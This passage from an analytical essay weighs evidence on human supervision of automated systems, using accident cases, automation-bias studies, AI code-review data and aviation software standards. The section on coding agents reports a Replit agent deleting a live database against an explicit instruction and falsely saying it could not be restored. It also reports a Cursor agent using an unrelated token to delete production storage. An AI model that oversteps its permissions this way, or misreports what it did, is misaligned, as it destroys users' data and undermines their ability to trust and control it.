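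AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. In January 1987 a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. During set-up, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If operators pressed the "set" button at random moments, roughly one press in 256 would coincide with a skipped check. A tester who pressed it 50 times would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault, and would have needed about 765 presses for a 95% chance of finding it.

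An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing bug. Students learning to use one at the University of Chicago sometimes blew its fuses three times a week by editing in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on even if nobody noticed a problem. AECL had not duplicated all of these protections in the Therac-25, which relied more on its software, and the same bug killed patients there.

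According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. After an early accident, the company changed some switches and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it admitted it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

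The European rocket Ariane 5 also inherited software from an earlier machine. It broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out the chain of events:

1. A program that aligned the navigation unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this feature so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not.
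2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. A number related to this speed grew too large to convert to a sixteen-bit integer, and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer read the navigation unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.
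5. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters away, and it destroyed itself as designed.

This was a common-cause failure of the kind Parnas had warned about. The engineers had provided the second unit only in case the first broke at random. The Board wrote that the navigation unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80% and believed that these values could not grow too large. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. A proof would have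 helped only if it assumed the right trajectory. If engineers had assumed Ariane 4's speeds, they might have proved that the number would always fit.

Nobody could have saved the rocket. It started to break up little more than two seconds after the navigation units failed, and they could not be restarted in flight.

### When people had time to act

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had much more time. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

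Knight's software split customers' large orders into smaller ones. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In 2012 they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched it on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When orders carrying the flag reached that server, it ran Power Peg, which no longer detected completed orders and kept sending more. The system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

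Knight's staff had warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large, unexpected position building up. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, and they tried to repair it while it traded. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

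In the first section's formula, Knight's staff lowered c by missing the warnings and then added to s by intervening wrongly. An automatic limit would have done better. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it.

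Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder case because its designers had counted on people to step in. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that Boeing added a program, MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high. MCAS used a single sensor to detect this. On 29 October 2018, the sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, a false reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the sensor's reading became false ten seconds after the pilots began to raise the nose for take-off.

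In both crashes MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) found, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, that the use of a single sensor met every certification requirement, partly because of mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond. ThePrint reports that pilots were supposed to recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. Boeing's engineers considered whether repeated activations called for a redesign, but the company decided that pilots could cope.

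The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the pilots on both flights had not responded as Boeing's safety assessment assumed. The bad sensor had also set off several other warnings, which added to the pilots' workload and did not lead them straight to the right procedure. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to these warnings together. The assessment therefore relied on something like premise 5, but nobody had measured c under realistic conditions.

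The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. The crew of Flight 610 never used them. The Ethiopian crew did, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Coding agents and live databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

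Lemkin's instruction was clear, but nothing in the system enforced it. Instructing a language model not to do something only makes the action less likely, whereas a database can be set up to block it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised two measures that do not require anyone to watch the agent. The company would automatically separate the databases developers use for testing from those customers rely on, and it would add a mode in which the agent could plan but not alter anything.

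A similar failure in April 2026 affected PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work on a test version of the product when it ran into a problem with its login details. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

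Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both, although Railway later recovered the data. As on Ariane 5, a single error caused the loss of both the original and its backup. The deletion took nine seconds, so someone who was only watching would have had almost no chance to stop it. A person who had to approve the command beforehand might have stopped it, if they had understood what the volume contained.

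Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. Lemkin and Crane were angry customers, and the companies that replied had products to defend. In 2026 several laboratories also reported that agents had reached real outside systems during misconfigured tests.

### Do serious failures begin in the requirements?

The table gives a judgement on each of the four questions. For the two coding agents, "specification" here means what the user had asked for.

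| Failure | Did the program break its specification? | Was the specification wrong or silent? | What mistaken assumption did people make? | Could a person have stepped in in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Yes, though little of it was in writing | Largely missing | Software could replace protective circuits | Not before the first overdose at Tyler, but perhaps before the second pulse |
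| Ariane 501 | No | Wrong about shutting down, silent about the trajectory | Speeds would stay within Ariane 4's range | No |
| Knight Capital | Yes, on one server | Silent about unused code and runaway orders | Nothing would switch on the old function | Yes, but staff made the problem worse |
| 737 MAX | No | Wrong to trust one sensor | Pilots would respond within seconds | Yes, in principle |
| Replit | Yes, it ignored an instruction | Silent, because no technical limit enforced the instruction | A written instruction would be enough | Only by approving the command beforehand |
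| PocketOS | Yes, the deletion was not part of the task | Silent about what the token allowed | The token could only manage web addresses | Only by approving the command beforehand |

Every failure involved a mistaken assumption about the software's surroundings, while only the Therac-25 and Knight cases involved an ordinary programming mistake. This fits the common claim that most serious software failures begin in the requirements, the needs and conditions that a specification is supposed to capture. But people often retell these cases because they are instructive, so counting them is weak evidence for that claim.

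Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents came from errors in requirements, such as omitted cases and mishandled conditions, but they give no figures. They say the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist who worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, classified 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. About half of them could have endangered the spacecraft. Some of these dangerous errors were in how parts of the software exchanged information; in others, the software did the wrong thing. The main cause of the second kind was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, which accounted for 62% of them on Voyager and 79% on Galileo. Mistakes confined to a single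 module were rare.

These percentages come from two projects in one organisation and cover only errors that testers found before they could do harm, so they do not describe software failures in general. Programmers had also tested each module separately before the modules were combined, which mainly removes coding errors. Suppose a project starts with 900 coding errors and 100 requirements errors. If early tests remove 99% of the coding errors and half of the requirements errors, 9 coding errors and 50 requirements errors remain. Requirements errors would then make up 85% of the errors found later, although they were only 10% of the original total.

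Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems for its guide *Out of Control* (1995) and attributed 44% of them mainly to inadequate specifications. It attributed another 15% to design and implementation, and about 20% to changes made after the system had entered service. The incidents involved control systems of all kinds, not only software. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 61% for the 44% figure.

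The claim is therefore plausible for safety-critical systems whose makers test carefully, but "most" is uncertain even for those systems. Ordinary business software gets less testing, so more of its failures may be simple bugs. Lutz's categories are also hard to apply to AI agents. She could compare a program with the documents its developers worked from, whereas a user may give an agent one sentence and rely on its training for the rest.

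Even experts who agree about what happened in an accident may classify the failure differently. An FDA memo quoted by Leveson and Turner complained of an apparent lack of documentation on the Therac-25's software specifications. One reader can call the failure a bug, because the machine obviously should not have fired with mismatched settings, while another can call it a missing requirement, because nobody had written that down. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) accepted the Board's chain of events but disputed its emphasis on software. He argued that the real faults lay in how engineers had established the requirements of the whole rocket and designed its computing system.

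The classification affects which remedy looks best. Better testing or a proof might have prevented an accident caused by a bug. A proof would not have prevented one caused by a gap in the specification, but a person who understood the system's purpose might have. This is the best argument these cases offer for supervision. But supervisors can share the designers' mistaken assumptions. Knight's staff suspected the new code because they believed the old function was gone, and the Tyler operator had come to believe from experience that the machine's error messages were harmless.

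### What accident records leave out

An investigation can refute a claim that something is impossible. AECL's engineers told hospitals several times that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and one measured overdose was enough to prove them wrong. Estimating how often overdoses happen takes much more information. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on its machine before the first accident, but Leveson and Turner give no total for all eleven machines. No one could be sure that every overdose had been counted, either. A government study they cite found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

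Investigators also mainly see projects that failed. The SEC found that Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation of new code, and it suggested that such a check could have prevented the loss, which is probably true. But judging how dangerous the omission was also requires knowing how many other brokers had no such rule and traded for years without trouble. Ariane 4 flew successfully with nearly the same navigation software, including the feature that kept the alignment program running. In 1989 that feature allowed a launch to go ahead after an interrupted countdown.

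In hindsight, the omission of the new trajectory from the navigation unit's specification looks more obvious than it was, because before the crash reviewers had to find it among a great many other possible problems. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviews on a programme of this size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures and that errors of this type are not easy to detect, but it still concluded that the reviews had contributed to the failure. A fairer test of a review method would give reviewers the documents of several projects, only some of which later failed, without telling them which.

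Companies can also learn too narrow a lesson from a failure. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems traded on leftover test data. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. AECL repaired one fault after another until regulators insisted on independent hardware safeguards. Waymo's recalls raise a similar concern. Decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

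Investigators may not even be able to establish how an AI agent failed. The Ariane investigators recovered both navigation units, read their memories, examined the code and reproduced the failure in simulation. An agent's logs can show which commands it ran, but nobody can read the reason for a decision from the model's code. Asking the agent does not establish the reason either. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this was more text from the same model, and no one could check it. Running the task again may not reproduce the failure, since the model may choose differently.

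Accident records also understate how often supervisors succeed, because an accident that a supervisor prevents is usually not investigated. The day before Flight 610 crashed, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using, continued to Jakarta and landed safely, but did not report everything that had happened. Investigators reconstructed that flight only because the next one crashed. The protective circuits on the Therac-20 also went almost unnoticed, and people learned what the circuits had been preventing only after patients had died on the newer Therac-25.

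## Studies of people supervising machines

Premise 5, that a person would stop enough wrong actions to be worth having, needs better evidence than accident reports. Such evidence includes cases in which people recognised false alarms in time, and experiments that count both the errors people catch and the errors they introduce.

### False missile warnings

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, the centre in Colorado that analysed the satellite and radar data, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched ones. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. The top duty officers at the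 three sites conferred, and the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

Borning (1987) explains in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* why the officers doubted the warning. NORAD itself saw no attack, the figures on the screens followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. A chip had failed in a computer that passed NORAD's results to other sites. This computer tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced the zero with random digits.

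A person caused an earlier false alarm on 9 November 1979 by feeding a tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that had a live connection to the warning system. Ten fighter aircraft took off during the six-minute alert.

Borning thought that neither alarm had come close to starting a war. He credited human judgement, but also procedures that gave the officers enough time and required an independent system to confirm an attack. Hardly anyone expected a war that night, which also helped the officers. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the daily chance of a real attack is one in a million. An alarm is then 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. In a severe crisis the daily chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000, and an alarm would be as likely to be real as false. Borning expected officers to be less ready to blame the computer in a crisis,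 when a mistaken response would be most dangerous.

The record is also short. The faulty chip caused another false alert on 6 June 1980, bringing the number that officers dismissed to three. Even officers who believed 63% of false alarms would have a 5% chance of dismissing three in a row.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the driving software. The timings below come from the NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

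| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software took her for a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | The software predicted that she would be in the car's path and began a one-second pause, without alerting the operator |
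| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

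The operator was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard against such inattention as a contributing factor.

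This crash shows a weakness in the first section's formula, which treats the machine's error rate, p, as the same with and without a supervisor. Uber relied on its operators, so it did without some automatic braking. If supervisors stop half of a machine's dangerous errors, but engineers rely on them and leave out a safeguard that would have stopped the other half, the supervised machine may be no safer than an unsupervised one with the safeguard. After the crash, Uber let both its own software and the Volvo's systems brake in emergencies.

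### The ironies of automation

Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth was studying why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and to respond when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. An operator who mostly watches gets little practice doing the job by hand. When the machine fails, the operator has to handle an unusually difficult situation with less skill than before, as the 737 MAX pilots did amid several warnings at once. Improving the machine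 makes this worse, because its failures become rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the most spending on operator training.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes about once every 2 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a person riding in a car would see this about once every 80,000 hours, or once in 40 years of full-time work.

Employers can offset some of this. Airlines train pilots in simulators, and airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners have something to find. Planting errors also lets an employer measure c, the share of errors that supervisors stop, at least for errors like the planted ones.

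### Following wrong advice

Many people who supervise AI decide whether to accept its recommendations. They often rely on the AI too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious each mammogram looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggested ratings wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures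 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These results make it possible to work out when such a supervisor would help. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but spoiled 17.7% of the right ones. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, they reduce the number of errors only if

0.455e > 0.177(1 − e),

which means that e must be above 28%. The inexperienced radiologists would help only if the machine were wrong more than half the time. A hospital might still want a radiologist to check a better machine, because this calculation counts all errors equally, and catching one missed cancer can be worth several needless follow-up tests.

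People may be no better at resisting wrong advice from other people. The same paper describes an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but Gaube and colleagues labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. A second human opinion might therefore mislead a supervisor as easily as a machine does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI.

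Asking people to decide before they see the advice seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the West Point military academy and members of the public made an identification before seeing an AI recommendation. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The task was quite different from reading mammograms, so the contrast with the radiologists is only suggestive. *Trusting the Tool* also lists deciding first among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer much easier to check.

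### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

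| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
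| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Adding AI helped people on average. But when the AI was better than the people at a task, adding people usually made the results worse. So as AI improves at a task, human involvement that used to improve the results can start to make them worse.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study in which an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is below the 73% the AI achieved by itself.

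A rough calculation supports this explanation. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, only one of them would be right in 36% of the bird cases and 48% of the review cases. To reach the observed accuracy, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of those bird cases but only 60% of those review cases. They would have been right in 69% of those review cases if they had always sided with the AI.

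Having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better, might help more. But only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human-AI combinations. An employer may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better, and choosing the better one after measuring both means that luck can inflate its score. The results also varied greatly between experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. More importantly for premise 5, the experiments measured overall performance, not how well people catch rare disasters. A supervisor who makes a few ordinary decisions worse could still be worth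 having if they prevent one catastrophe.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

Many software companies have a second programmer review each change before it joins the main program. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The researchers cautiously estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and they attribute the rest of the increase to company-wide changes.

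The number of changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

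After human reviewers began to review less, the company's developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. Both should have increased if human reviewers had been stopping many serious bugs. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the bugs instead, or human reviewers had never caught many. The bugs may also still be there, because these measures miss many defects. Nor do they measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The result is therefore weak evidence against premise 5, and only for work that people can undo. We can infer little from it about actions like the Replit agent's deletion of a live database.

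AI-written changes sometimes get as much human review as other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it.

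For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. One, who leads development of crew-planning software for airlines, described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Most of the AI's outputs are right, but nobody knows which are wrong, so people can't rely on any without checking. In several of the companies, the need for checking was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

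A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but each one takes longer to find. If a check takes 15 minutes and one output in five is wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing finds an error every 75 minutes on average. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer finds one every 250 hours. At that rate, the reviewer faces the same problem as Mackworth's volunteers, and the employer has good reason to question whether the checks are worth paying for.

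Some of the practitioners also worried about the loss of skills. One who works in banking said colleagues who left their thinking to AI were losing the ability to judge its answers. Others described junior programmers who accepted suggestions they could not assess. Bainbridge had warned that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills.

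### Whether a person must stay involved

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should always have responsible human oversight. They call AI "fully autonomous" if it can develop its own objectives without such oversight. A driverless train is not fully autonomous in this sense, because it only pursues the objectives its designers set. The paper gives 12 arguments, including that AI systems learn to score well by unintended means, that a model's written reasoning may leave out part of how it reached an answer, and that a system that changed its own goals could threaten humanity.

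These arguments give reasons to expect harm from AI, but they don't show that a person would prevent it. One of the 12 is that users trust AI blindly, which is also a reason to doubt human overseers. Adewumi and colleagues reject AI companies' safety measures as a substitute for human oversight because those measures don't guarantee safety, but human oversight doesn't guarantee it either. They leave developers to decide what form oversight should take in each case.

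*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes matching human control to risk. AI could handle routine data entry alone, but people would make the final decisions in high-risk work such as robotic surgery. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that risk alone is not enough to decide how much control people should have. Where the AI makes better decisions than the person, giving the person the final say could do the most harm in the most dangerous work.

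Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue for a narrower requirement, that every AI system needs "anchors", which are points where outside information or a human standard enters the system. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one stayed true to its goal, a monitor that sees only the records must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. For example, neither a person nor a program can tell whether a work in a paper's bibliography exists without looking it up outside the paper.

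The check can be automatic, because a program can search a library catalogue. Li and colleagues therefore accept that people can exercise judgement when they design a system instead of while it runs. But they argue that people must still decide which goals and standards the system follows and when to change them. This resembles what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls keeping people "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance but don't approve or monitor individual decisions. A system that people oversee only in this way is unsupervised by the definition in the first section.

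Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check a long task. Let p be the chance that each step is right if all the earlier ones were, L the number of steps between checks, q the chance that a check corrects an error that reaches it, and k the number of checks. The chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is then at most

1 − (p^L + (1 − p^L)q)^k.

With p = 0.95, a run of 13 steps has at least an even chance of being free of errors. A 100-step task with checks at most 13 steps apart needs eight checks, and if q is 0.99, the chance that an error remains is at most 3.8%. If each check corrects only half of the errors, that limit rises to 89%, which is almost no guarantee. The formula also assumes that checks never spoil correct work, but even the very experienced radiologists spoiled some of the right suggestions, and they corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones. The result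 therefore depends heavily on who or what does the checking.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, although for remote biometric identification it normally requires two people to confirm a match. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

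Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can give false reassurance. People often cannot do the checking that the policies assign to them, but an agency can still justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that somebody is checking it. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that its proposed form of oversight works. By that standard, Uber would have needed more than an operator in the driver's seat. It would have had to measure how often its operators noticed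 a hazard after watching the car drive itself for 19 minutes, as the operator in Tempe had.

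## What regulators and engineers ask for before the human leaves

Regulators already approve machines whose safety nobody can measure in advance. An aircraft maker cannot run new flight software for the billions of hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the FAA and EASA accept indirect evidence when they approve airliners that depend on such software. Aviation prescribes how developers must build and check their software, while other industries ask for a written argument that the system is safe. Engineers may also add a simple mechanism that takes control when the complicated software approaches an unsafe state.

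### Process standards

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Analysts first work out the worst effect that a failure of a piece of software could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
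|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, with much less margin for safety | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The developer writes requirements, derives a design and code from them, and records which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code, then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, the developer must find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose and need to be removed. A check like this would have made it hard for Knight Capital to overlook its abandoned Power Peg function. At level A, someone other than the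 author must also verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the aircraft is on the ground and either the throttle is idle or the pilot has pulled a lever. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to satisfy the level A rule on conditions.

| Test | On the ground | Throttle idle | Lever pulled | Panels rise |
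|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the throttle, and tests 3 and 4 for the lever. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

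Software that meets all 71 objectives still has no failure probability. Analysts may not treat level A as a failure rate like the one they could calculate from a valve's record of breaking. The standard requires the developer to do a great deal of careful work, and an inspector can check whether the developer did it.

Airlines have used software built to DO-178C or its earlier editions for decades, and investigators have rarely traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its requirements. Nobody knows how much the standard contributed to this record, because airliners also have trained crews, backup systems and thorough investigations after every serious accident. Daniel Jackson objected in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that there was no compelling evidence that following any particular practice makes software dependable. He singled out the level A rule on conditions, which was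 already in the previous edition, DO-178B, as extremely costly and pointed out that studies had yet to confirm its benefits.

Following the process also does little to correct a bad requirement. Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, because the designers used turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The wheels slid without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Tracing each line of code to that requirement would not have shown that the requirement was wrong.

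The severity rating can be wrong too. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it expected the pilots to correct the problem. That rating helped justify a single-sensor design. So a process standard can depend on how well a human supervisor performs, even when the standard covers only machinery.

Neural networks do not fit the standard well, because running every line of code reveals almost nothing about how a network behaves, and nobody can trace each of its learned weights to a requirement.

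### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer makes a claim about a system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Jackson wanted an outside reviewer to be able to check this argument with much less effort than it took to write. The argument should leave no gaps for the reviewer to fill by intuition, and it should not rest on bad inferences, such as assuming without evidence that components fail independently.

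Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to travel unsupervised on the pavements of one district at up to 2 metres a second. The company claims that, at least 999 times in 1,000, the robot will stop before touching a person standing in its path.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot detects a standing person from at least 2 metres away | 3,000 test approaches without a miss |
| After detecting somebody, it stops within 1.1 metres | Braking tests and a calculation |
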